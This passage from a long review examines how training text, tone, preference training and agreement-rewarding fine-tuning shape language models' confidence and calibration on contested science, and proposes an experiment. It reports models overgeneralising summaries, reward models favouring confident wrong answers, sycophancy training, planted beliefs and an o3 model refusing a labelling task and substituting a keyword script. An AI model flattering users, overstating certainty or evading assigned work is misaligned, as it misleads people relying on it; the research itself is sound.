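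The researchers then gave ten models new situations, each with six possible replies, and recorded which reply each model assigned the highest probability. The share of cases in which this reply expressed the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%, on kinds of questions that the training had not covered. Training on neutral replies did not produce this shift.

On factual questions, copies trained on the "incapable" replies chose "I don't know" 7 to 16 percentage points more often than copies trained on the "capable" ones. Without that option, both answered equally many questions correctly, so their knowledge was about the same. On questions that both could answer, the "incapable" copies chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. So training text that contains no factual questions can change how readily a model answers them. Because the comparison is between two trained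 copies, though, it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the "incapable" copies answering less readily and how much from the "capable" copies answering more readily.

By analogy, text by people who sound certain might make a model say "I don't know" less often, even on subjects the text doesn't cover. This is a guess, because a belief about one's own competence differs from a belief about plastics. The shift also depended on how the sentences were presented. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 22.0 points when they appeared as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they appeared as another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. Campaign pages are other people's documents, so they would probably have a weaker effect than example answers written as the assistant's own.

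Models also seem to learn conventions about when to hedge from their training text. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model only on Classical Chinese, with no further training as an assistant. The model assigned much lower probability to invented historical events than to real ones. Yet it used expressions such as "I don't know" less often in answers to unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than in answers to familiar ones (8.3%). In its training texts, officials often profess ignorance out of politeness before giving a detailed answer. The difference in rates comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, so it is only suggestive.

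### Rewriting an assistant's answers

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, came closer to isolating tone. They took 3,667 exchanges between people and chatbots, had each reply rewritten to sound warmer while keeping its content, and trained five models on the rewritten exchanges. The models' error rate on factual questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 on medical exam questions. For three of the models, the researchers also trained copies on the same replies rewritten in a cold, terse style. The error rates of those copies ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

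The style of the training text can therefore affect whether answers are right. But warmth differs from advocacy, and the questions had known answers. The warm rewrites also used validating language, such as "you're right to worry", which can add a little content along with the tone.

Rewarding good arguments can make a model more decisive without making it more accurate. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) had a small Gemma model argue about moral dilemmas and rewarded the arguments the model itself judged best. On everyday advice, the share of indirect, hedged replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2% when the model scored itself, and by about 11 points when a larger model did the scoring. Accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. "Must" and "should" became much more common in the model's arguments, but so did "may" and "might",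 so a simple count of hedges would not have shown the change.

### One-sided text in the prompt

More researchers have shown persuasive text to a finished model than have trained a model on it, which is much harder. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five models 30 divisive questions about history, politics and religion, with and without a short list of arguments for one side. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" to 10% of the questions without the list and 43% with it. Arguments borrowed from other questions worked consistently less well, so the content mattered. The arguments were plain sentences without rhetorical devices, so one-sidedness can sway a model without an advocate's tone.

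In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models read up to 80,000 words of political writing. Afterward, Grok 4 changed its stated view on 27.2% of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its stated view on 13.0% of questions but its choice of action on 25.6%, so asking only for opinions would have missed much of the change. Ten rounds of debate changed GPT-5's view in 54.7% of cases, but the debates were about moral dilemmas and safety, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the reading results.

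The most relevant of these tests, *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gave 22 models the abstracts of 30 cancer trials in which the treatment had shown no significant benefit on its main measures. Each abstract came in two versions, one with "spin" (wording that overstates the benefit) and one without. The models rated the likely benefit to patients from 0 to 10. Spin had raised human experts' ratings by 0.71 points, and it raised every model's ratings by more. Many of the models could recognise spin when asked to look for it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time.

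This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of tone. In one pair, the version without spin added the death rates in each group, which the original abstract had left out. A reader who rates the treatment lower after reading that version may be reacting to the death rates rather than the wording.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six models out of correct answers with false arguments over several turns. Answers to medical questions were the easiest to change. Politer wording made GPT-4o-mini less resistant on these questions, lowering its score from 43% to 32%, but raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from about 2% to 12%. Asking the models to state their confidence made them abandon correct answers sooner, so measuring confidence can change it.

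### Why reading and training can differ

When an argument is in its prompt, a model can weigh it against what it learned in training, but it can also take it as a hint about what the user wants to hear. During training there is no user to agree with and usually no question to answer, and some of what the model learns may never show in its later answers about the subject.

A few sentences in a prompt can reverse a model's answer, whereas Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of training documents to plant a claim. However, the claims planted this way held up better when challenged.

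Direct comparisons don't agree on which effect is larger:

- In an earlier version of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), instructing two models to be warm reduced their accuracy by less, and less consistently, than training did.
- De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found the reverse for directness. Four examples in the prompt nearly eliminated hedged advice, which training had only reduced.
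- In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, describing a belief in the prompt also shifted the models' choices. That shift vanished once the researchers allowed for how closely each reply resembled the wording of the prompt. The trained shift remained.

Prompt experiments take little compute and can help identify effects worth testing, but training could produce larger or smaller effects than prompting does.

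### The missing experiment

The experiment that would answer the question directly is affordable, and microplastics in the brain would suit it well. Researchers would start with a packet of about twelve findings, each with its method, its main number and its main caveat. The packet would include the brain measurements by Nihart's team, the objection about fat, the particles found in olfactory bulbs, and the animal studies. A language model would then turn the packet into news stories, leaflets and reviews of about 800 tokens, in seven versions:

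| Evidence on the page | Even tone | Alarmist tone | Dismissive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve findings, with caveats | A | B | C |
| Only findings that suggest large amounts or harm | D | E | |
| Only findings that cast doubt | F | | G |

Versions A, B and C cite the same evidence, so a difference between copies of the model trained on them would be due to tone. Versions A, D and F share a tone but differ in which findings they cite. Each page needs a matching page of the same type and length in every other version. Neutral background about how factories make plastic could fill the gaps left by shorter lists of findings.

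An alarmist page could use loaded words, boosters, rhetorical questions and calls to act, but in version B it would still have to state every number and caveat. People who don't know the experiment's purpose should check that it does and rate its tone. A booster such as "proves" also makes a claim about how strong the evidence is, but that claim should add almost nothing when the page gives all the evidence.

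An eighth set of pages, only about how plastic is made, would measure the general damage that narrow training can do. The experiment needs at least two model families, because Llama and Mistral behaved so differently, and at least three training runs per version. Olmo 3 would be a good choice for one family, because researchers can search its training data for material about microplastics. They should test its pretrained and assistant versions separately. Doses of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 pages, each mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, would cover the range in which models adopted planted claims.

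After training, the researchers would measure confidence in the following statements and compare it with the untrained model's.

| What to measure | Example | What would be a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People swallow microplastics. | A fall, since this is well established |
| Presence | Some plastic reaches the human brain. | Near-certainty either way |
| Amount | A typical brain contains more than 1 gram of plastic. | Near-certainty either way |
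| Harm | Plastic in the brain causes dementia. | Near-certainty either way |
| Unrelated open questions | Neanderthals could speak. | Bolder answers, whichever side the model favoured |
| Related opinions | Governments should ban single-use plastics. | A shift that goes beyond any change on amount and harm |

Each statement needs about twenty phrasings, and half should be negated because some models tend to say yes. The researchers should record token probabilities, stated percentages and the wording of free answers in separate conversations, since asking for a percentage can change the answer. They should also offer "I don't know" as an option and include some practical tasks, such as advising a parent on which bottle to buy.

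Let $L$ be the log-odds that a trained copy gives to one statement, such as the one about harm. The effects of alarmist tone and of selecting evidence for harm are then

$$\text{tone} = L_B - L_A, \qquad \text{selection} = L_D - L_A,$$

and the extra effect of combining them is $L_E - L_B - L_D + L_A$. If tone changes credence, alarmist pages should raise $L$ and dismissive pages should lower it. If it works through register or the author's attitudes instead, the unrelated questions and the opinions about bans should show it.

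Researchers can also put the same pages in the prompt of a copy of the model that hasn't been trained on them, to compare the effects of prompting and training. They should also train a separate copy on a simple false claim, using the same number of pages. If that copy doesn't learn the claim, a finding that tone has no effect may only mean that the training was too short.

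## Assistants compared with experts' grading of the evidence

That experiment hasn't been done, but researchers have tested whether finished assistants are more confident where experts consider the evidence stronger. These tests can reveal misplaced confidence, but they can't show that advocacy-toned text caused it, because a finished assistant's answers reflect every stage of its training.

### Guessing the experts' confidence level

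IPCC authors often end a sentence with a confidence level in brackets, such as "(medium confidence)". Lacombe and colleagues collected 8,094 of these sentences from the IPCC's latest reports, hid the labels on a test set of 300, and asked models to supply them. The options were low, medium, high and very high, so random guessing would score 25%. Three college-educated people who weren't climate experts did the same task. The researchers also trained a small classifier on the other 7,794 sentences.

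| Who or what chose the label | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| Small classifier trained on labelled sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without search | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Keyword program that OpenAI's o3 wrote | 40.7% |
| Three non-experts | 36.2% |

The best model without search agreed with the experts a little less than half the time. With only 300 sentences, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the classifier's 5-point lead could be due to chance. The researchers also gave the classifier some help by adjusting its training data to match the mix of labels in the test.

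A model can get part of its score from wording alone. When the researchers gave o3 all 300 sentences at once, it refused to label them and eventually wrote a short program to do it. The program labelled sentences "high" if they contained "very likely", "medium" if they contained "suggest" and "low" if they contained "unlikely", and it did at least as well as the three people. Thelwall says the model that rated claims in journal articles may similarly have responded to hedges or used the topic as an indirect cue. An assistant that judges evidence this way would tend to overrate a campaigner's page, because campaigners use few hedges.

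Lacombe and colleagues scored the labels from 0 (low) to 3 (very high). Most models' answers averaged 0.2 to 0.4 of a level too high, though Gemini 2.5 Pro without search averaged only 0.07 too high. The models mainly overrated statements with low or medium labels. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, since any wrong answer about a "low" statement must be too high. But random guessing would likewise underrate "very high" statements, so the upward average suggests that most models really were overconfident.

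The small model Gemma 2B had an average bias near zero but chose the right label only 34% of the time, so a low average bias doesn't prove good judgement.

The researchers also varied how long Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason before answering. It scored 41.7% with no reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with 768 tokens and 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. Its overconfidence rose from 6% to 21% over the first few hundred tokens.

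A repeat of the test used the IARC groups of 1,053 substances and other exposures. A little reasoning lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 62.4%, and overconfidence rose from 16% to as much as 36%.

Lacombe and colleagues tested only one model, and its accuracy later recovered, so their conclusion that longer reasoning consistently harms calibration is too strong. The rise in overconfidence is more convincing than the changes in accuracy, because it was large on both sets of labels. Still, the best model without search was a reasoning model.

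The IARC list includes processed meat, red meat and ionising radiation, so this test covers topics close to the disputed questions about diet and the environment. The scores look better than those for climate, but about half the list is in Group 3 ("not classifiable"), and a model that always gave that answer would score nearly 50%.

The commercial models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) later tested 19 models, all open and with up to 32 billion parameters. They took 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, whose authors also grade their confidence, and measured the probability that each model gave to each confidence label. When the models saw only the claim, Mistral 7B was right 52.9% of the time, Qwen2.5 7B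 50.5% and Llama 3.1 8B 31.8%.

Because 53.9% of the claims had the label "high", a model that always chose "high" would have beaten all three. Gemma 3 270M, which is far too small to have learned much climate science, scored 54.2%. Only 13 claims had the label "low", so this test could hardly detect overconfidence about the weakest evidence.

Koneru and colleagues also used a score that penalises a distant label more than a neighbouring one. With the labels numbered from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), the ranked probability score is

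$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i - \mathbf{1}[y \le k]\Bigr)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to label $i$, $y$ is the experts' label, and $\mathbf{1}[y \le k]$ is 1 if $y$ is at most $k$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the experts chose "medium", a model that puts all its probability on "high" scores 1, and one that puts it all on "very high" scores 2. Splitting the probability evenly between "medium" and "high" gives 0.25. This is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, but it suits expert grades better because it doesn't require converting "medium" into a percentage.

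Both accuracy and this score generally improved when the prompt included the assessment's account of the evidence and its gaps. This suggests that many models can use a balanced summary of the evidence when they have one. We can learn less from the last addition to the prompt, the experts' explanation of their confidence, because it normally includes the confidence level.

### What search adds

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 48.7% to 89.3%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did almost as well, at 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that models need better access to evidence more than longer reasoning. But the IPCC publishes these sentences online with the label at the end, so a search could return the answer itself. The researchers didn't check how often this happened.

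The assistants probably looked up the IPCC's label often. Choosing among four confidence levels is a matter of judgement, and even climate scientists who read the same studies might agree with the IPCC less than nine times out of ten. Researchers could test this by blocking pages that reproduce the reports, or by using an unpublished assessment. If accuracy then fell back towards 50%, most of the original gain would have come from looking up the label.

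An assistant that looks up the IPCC's confidence level still gives a useful answer to someone asking about a climate claim. But no expert body has graded some questions, such as how much plastic is in the brain. For those, a search may return news stories and campaign pages, and the assistant has to judge the evidence itself.

### Summaries that broaden a claim

People also ask assistants to summarise individual studies. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion:

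- replacing a statement about particular people or numbers with a generic
- changing the past tense to the present, as in "reduced" to "reduces"
- turning a finding into a recommendation

Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20% contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The table shows the share of summaries that did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
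|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

The paper's main result, after subtracting the original 20%, is that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases, depending on the model and the request. Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people think of something more when told not to, but they didn't test that explanation.

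The paper reports no significant difference between Claude's summaries and the original abstracts. This does not show that there was no difference, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share was twice that of the abstracts, and 100 abstracts is a small sample. ChatGPT-4.5 had almost the same share, and the paper reports its difference from the abstracts as significant.

The comparison with human writers used 100 medical articles and three models. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service in which medical experts summarise research for doctors. Because this is a ratio of odds, if 40% of the human summaries had broad conclusions, for example, about 76% of the models' summaries would.

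In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects to both comparisons because abstracts in leading medical journals are unusually cautious and *Journal Watch* is written by specialists for specialists. Grawitch also argues that readers expect a summary to explain what a result means, so some broadening is to be expected. The study also didn't judge whether the broader claims were warranted, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge. They also say that press offices might exaggerate more than *Journal Watch* does.

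Grawitch is right that the measure can't separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. The published breakdown for the older models makes this problem look worse, because in all eight sets of results the number of summaries counted as overgeneralised equals the number that changed from past to present tense. The total therefore seems to have been determined by tense, even though many summaries also dropped numbers or added recommendations.

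In the later study by Peters and colleagues, people and chatbots together rated past-tense conclusions about a third of a point narrower than generics on a five-point scale, and very slightly more credible.

Other changes in the summaries were more serious. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two once-weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It left out the doses and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety that was not in the abstract's conclusion.

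The argument that abstracts are too cautious to serve as a standard is weaker. In most of the journals Thelwall examined, abstracts made stronger claims than discussions, so a model that strengthens an abstract further may be exaggerating a claim that was already too strong.

Evidence on newer models is limited and mixed. In an informal test on a single article, Grawitch tried the study's three prompts with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the same errors did not reliably appear. Peters and colleagues asked people and chatbots which of four wordings would best report a typical finding. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified generic statement ("XYZ is an effective treatment") 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. Most people preferred "this study suggests", as did DeepSeek-V3.1.

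Fidelity to a source is also a different goal from calibration. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses a grading scheme in which a faithful summary keeps the strength of the original claim, even if the claim is false. It labels a summary that weakens "proved" as "hedging". By this standard, a model that sensibly tones down a campaign leaflet has made a mistake. But *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that confident language doesn't show that a claim is overstated. A test of how assistants handle advocacy needs to compare each summary with both the source text and the evidence.

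### When the sources disagree

An assistant that searches the web about a disputed question will often find pages that contradict each other. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested six small open models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web page supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. They measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The table shows averages across the six models.

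| What the model read | Correct answers | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 82.4% | 0.15 |
| The correct page | 91.6% | 0.06 |
| The incorrect page | 42.5% | 0.46 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.08 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 0.17 |

After reading only the incorrect page, the models were wrong more often than right, and their confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The pages were ordinary web pages, often informal and assertive. The paper's example calls vaping "not something harmful at all". The result shows that one misleading page can easily override what a small model already knows, but the experiment didn't vary tone separately from content.

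Conflict between pages had surprisingly little effect on the models' confidence. Placing the correct page before an incorrect one barely changed average confidence, and most models' confidence rose slightly. Han and colleagues conclude that confidence often depends on which page dominates the answer rather than on whether the pages conflict. This could be partly reasonable, since the correct page usually agreed with what the models had already learned. But adding an incorrect page to a correct one lowered average confidence by about 5 points.

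The effect of order is harder to defend, because the evidence is the same either way. Swapping the two pages changed 11–25% of answers, depending on the model. With the incorrect page first, average accuracy fell by 11 points and average confidence by only 1.

In one case, Qwen3-8B was given two pages and had to answer whether exercise can lower cholesterol. It gave "yes" a probability of almost 100% with the pages in one order and almost 0% in the other. The answer key lists "yes", but the two pages only partly support that answer. One says exercise raises "good" cholesterol and lowers other blood fats, while the other says it doesn't lower cholesterol directly. A careful answer would explain the difference, but the yes-or-no format didn't allow that.

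The newest of the six, Qwen3.5-9B, was much less sensitive to order. Its accuracy differed by only 2 points, so this weakness may be fading.

Longer answers can at least acknowledge a disagreement. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether they do. A language model splits an answer into claims and checks each one against every source. A claim counts as conflicted if at least one source supports it and at least one contradicts it. "Everyone should get vaccinated" would be conflicted if some sources describe exceptions. "Most people should get vaccinated, except those with certain allergies" would not, because both sets of sources support part of it.

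Three models wrote short reports on 100 contentious questions, using sources that disagreed. The table shows the average share of conflicted claims per report.

| Model | Plain request | Told to hedge and consider all sides | Given detailed rules on hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

About half the claims therefore took a side that at least one source disputed, and telling the models to be balanced barely helped. But the score can penalize a balanced report, because the method may count two conflicted claims when one sentence gives a group's view and the next gives the opposing view. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be why the detailed rules, which asked models to attribute each claim, had so little effect.

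The method also treats all sources as equally reliable. If nine good studies support a claim and one conspiracy website denies it, the claim counts as conflicted, so a model could improve its score through false balance. A second measure, the average share of relevant sources that contradict each claim, was only about 0.15 for the GPT models. Dividing this by the share of conflicted claims suggests that, on average, fewer than a third of the relevant sources opposed a conflicted claim. The models mostly agreed with the majority of their sources, which may or may not have been justified.

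Models can also make mistakes by following the majority of their sources. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues told models where their sources conflicted and asked them to answer again, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. But one model that had correctly said chewing gum is legal in Singapore (only its import and sale are banned) changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages said chewing it was illegal. An organised campaign that fills the search results could have the same effect.

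### Putting uncertainty into words

Even an assistant with the right probability could choose the wrong words for it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates for events such as a flood or an allergic reaction. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on whether its phrases grew stronger as the numbers did, with a penalty for phrases it never used.

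GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its phrases were within about 8 percentage points, on average, of the probabilities that experts attach to them. The other models were much less accurate. All nine models, including GPT-5.4, overstated likelihood on average, but GPT-5.4 did so by only about 1 point.

For certainty, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 and no model scored above 0.40. The models kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whether the estimates were tightly grouped or more spread out. Including the summary figures in the prompt didn't help, so the problem seems to be word choice rather than arithmetic.

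These low scores probably exaggerate the problem. Even in the least certain cases, the estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" was never a sensible choice, yet models lost marks for avoiding it. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured certainty by the spread of the estimates instead of the sample size behind them, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

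This gap matters for contested science because readers need to know both how likely a claim is and how solid the evidence for it is. An assistant that handles only likelihood well may use the same words for a 70% estimate based on dozens of trials and one based on a single small study. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since the spread of a set of estimates is much simpler than the quality of scientific evidence.

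### Why the cause is hard to identify

An assistant might call a Group 2B substance ("possibly carcinogenic") a proven cause of cancer for several reasons. It may have learned the claim from campaign pages. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters may reward confident, widely applicable answers during preference training, which could produce the same error without any advocacy in the training text. The assistant could also be repeating a page it has just found, or a test may have forced it to pick one label when it would otherwise have hedged.

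None of these experiments compared models trained on different text, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the errors don't look like effects of advocacy. Vague phrases such as "somewhat certain" are the opposite of a campaigner's style, and a preference for whichever page comes first is unrelated to tone.

The IARC list could provide a better clue. Group 2B includes the sweetener aspartame, the subject of years of public campaigning, and traditional Asian pickled vegetables, which have drawn very little. If alarmist text raises a model's confidence, the model should overrate the danger of aspartame more than that of pickled vegetables, and the same should hold for other pairs with equal grades but unequal campaigning. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because aspartame has also attracted more research and reassurance from industry. With an open model such as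 Olmo 3, researchers could count the alarming and reassuring pages about each substance in the training data, then check whether the balance predicts the model's errors.

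## Assistant training and agreement with users

Researchers can narrow down the source of an assistant's confidence by testing copies of an open model saved after each stage of training. If the model is already overconfident after pretraining, preference training can't be the original cause. These tests have produced conflicting results, partly because they measure different things. An assistant may also sound sure of a claim only because the user believes it.

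### Whether pretraining or fine-tuning sets a stance

The best evidence linking training text to a model's opinions concerns politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from each stage of Olmo 3's training. They used a language model to classify whether each document supported or opposed eight policies, such as restricting migration or expanding environmental protection. They calculated the data's stance on each policy as $(S-O)/(S+O)$, where $S$ is the number of documents supporting it and $O$ the number opposing it. They then gave the model 239 statements from European voting guides, in many wordings, and compared its stances with those of the data.

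The stances in the late pretraining data had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the base model (the model before any assistant training). The correlation between each later stage's data and the resulting model was 0.96 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 for preference training. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining already establishes this match.

Each correlation uses only eight points, one per policy. The 95% intervals run from 0.59 to 0.98 for the base model and from 0.80 to 0.99 after fine-tuning, so the apparent rise could be chance. The study's four pretraining collections also closely resembled one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so the base model would probably have matched a collection it had never seen almost as well. The base model leans the same way as web text in general, but the correlation can't show which documents caused this.

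In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that assistant training introduces the partisan pattern or greatly amplifies it. They gave American survey questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models and scored the answers on a scale built from real voters' answers. On the 2022 questions, the average strong Democrat scored about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4. Most of the base models' scores were near the political centre. The tuned versions were 1.0 to 3.4 points further left, close to the strong Democrats.

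Both findings could be correct, because a correlation does not measure how strong a model's stances are. If fine-tuning tripled the strength of every stance, the model's correlation with the training data would stay the same, but its position on a scale of voters would change a lot. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's stances pointed in the same direction at every stage and that the base model's were weak. Pretraining may therefore determine which side a model takes, and fine-tuning may determine how consistently it takes that side.

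The base models in the American test may also have looked more centrist than they were, because a model that answers erratically scores near the middle. The researchers dropped a fourth model whose base version always chose the first option. They presented the options in both orders to detect this bias, but that wouldn't detect a tendency to answer "Support" to everything. Ceron and colleagues guarded against this by including negated and reversed statements.

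The Olmo 3 data suggests how fine-tuning could strengthen a stance. Only 2.6% of the fine-tuning documents leaned left or right, compared with 4.9% in the late pretraining data. But left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in the fine-tuning data, compared with 1.7 to 1 in the late pretraining data. A small, lopsided set of example answers might similarly affect how an assistant talks about a preservative. This extrapolates from politics, where opinions depend on values as well as evidence, and neither study measured confidence in a scientific claim.

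### Which stage makes a model overconfident

The evidence that assistant training affects confidence is clearer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The average expected calibration error was 0.06 for the base versions, 0.19 for the tuned versions, and 0.22 for the tuned versions with the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's words from the assistant's. Accuracy improved by about 5 percentage points over the same steps. The increase in calibration error varied widely across models. It rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

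The same researchers then placed each of the four options in either the assistant's message or the user's and asked the model how likely that option was to be right. All six models were more confident when the answer appeared in the assistant's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points when measured by token probabilities and 27 when the models chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high". Three of the four options were wrong, and the researchers had inserted them into the assistant's message, so the models had no good reason to trust them more. An assistant that starts a conversation by repeating a campaign claim might therefore overstate its confidence in that claim when the user asks how sure it is.

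It is harder to say which part of assistant training does the damage:

- *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes training one small model in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning gave a calibration error of only 0.034. A right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one 88% of the time after fine-tuning, 81% after reinforcement learning and 79% after direct preference optimisation.
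- *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows confident errors through two openly documented models. It places the start of the problem at supervised fine-tuning, with preference training and reinforcement learning making it worse.
- *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning left a model poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but made its confidence the most useful guide once the reasoning was complete.

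The disagreement about fine-tuning probably comes from the training data. In the first experiment, the researchers trained the model on correct answers to the same seven kinds of task they tested. General assistant training covers far more subjects and includes many questions on which the model has to imitate an answer without the knowledge behind it. Questions about contested science are more like these than like the tasks in the first experiment.

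In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace a model's stated confidence to particular training documents. For each question, they retrieved ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability. They estimated each document's influence by checking whether training on it would move the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the model's own reply.

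Documents about the subject had more influence than documents about confidence in about 44% of pairings for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, compared with about 59% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Xia and colleagues suggest that the larger model may imitate the language of certainty without grounding it in the subject. This would fit the idea that a model can learn to sound confident from text on unrelated topics.

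The evidence for that reading is weak, though, because the scores hardly changed when the researchers removed the stated probability from the calculation. The method may therefore identify documents that resemble a request for confidence, rather than explain why a model answered 90% instead of 60%.

### How preference training rewards assurance

Preference training can raise expressed confidence because the judge often prefers an assured answer. A reward model is a model that stands in for human judges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models with pairs of answers that differed only in how sure they sounded. One began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the other just gave the answer.

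All five reward models ranked wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged, although a good judge should do the reverse. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. In the best model, the preferred confidence level correlated only modestly with whether the answer was right (0.35).

The bias seems to start with human raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews research finding that raters dislike expressions of uncertainty and are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. They may therefore favor a confident wrong answer both for its tone and because they miss the error.

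Even a small bias in the scores can have a large effect on an assistant. In the usual setup, training maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and a number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose an assured answer and a hedged one have the same content, but the assured one scores higher by $\delta$. At the optimum, the odds of the model giving the assured answer are

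$$\frac{\pi(\text{assured})}{\pi(\text{hedged})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{assured})}{\pi_0(\text{hedged})}\; e^{\delta/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability and $\pi$ is the trained model's. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the odds rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that hedged half the time would then hedge 12% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but the formula contains nothing about the evidence. The push towards assurance is the same for a settled question as for an open one.

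Advocacy-toned text could make this worse. If a model has learned from such text to describe the preservative assertively, preference training can select that description over a hedged one. Fein and colleagues didn't train any assistants with their reward models, and they used questions with known answers, so their results don't indicate how large this effect is.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports how often models hedged without being asked to. They hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%). But hedges were a poor warning sign, because 75.3% of wrong answers had none and 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong.

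Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used assertive language. Most of the excess confidence therefore came from plain, unqualified statements, which differ from a campaigner's style. When a question left out what it referred to, only 5.7% of the models' attempted answers mentioned the omission or stated an assumption. The question "Is this preservative harmful?" has a similar gap because it omits the dose.

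### Rewarding a model for agreeing

Rewarding sycophancy should harm a model's calibration if training it to please users also makes it worse at judging what is true. Sahoo (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. The model received 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it, and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for using words that express certainty.

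On 1,000 MMLU questions, the calibration error was 0.097 before this training and 0.103 after it. This increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.38) and was not the collapse described in the paper's title. A control model trained on ordinary trivia with correct answers scored 0.099.

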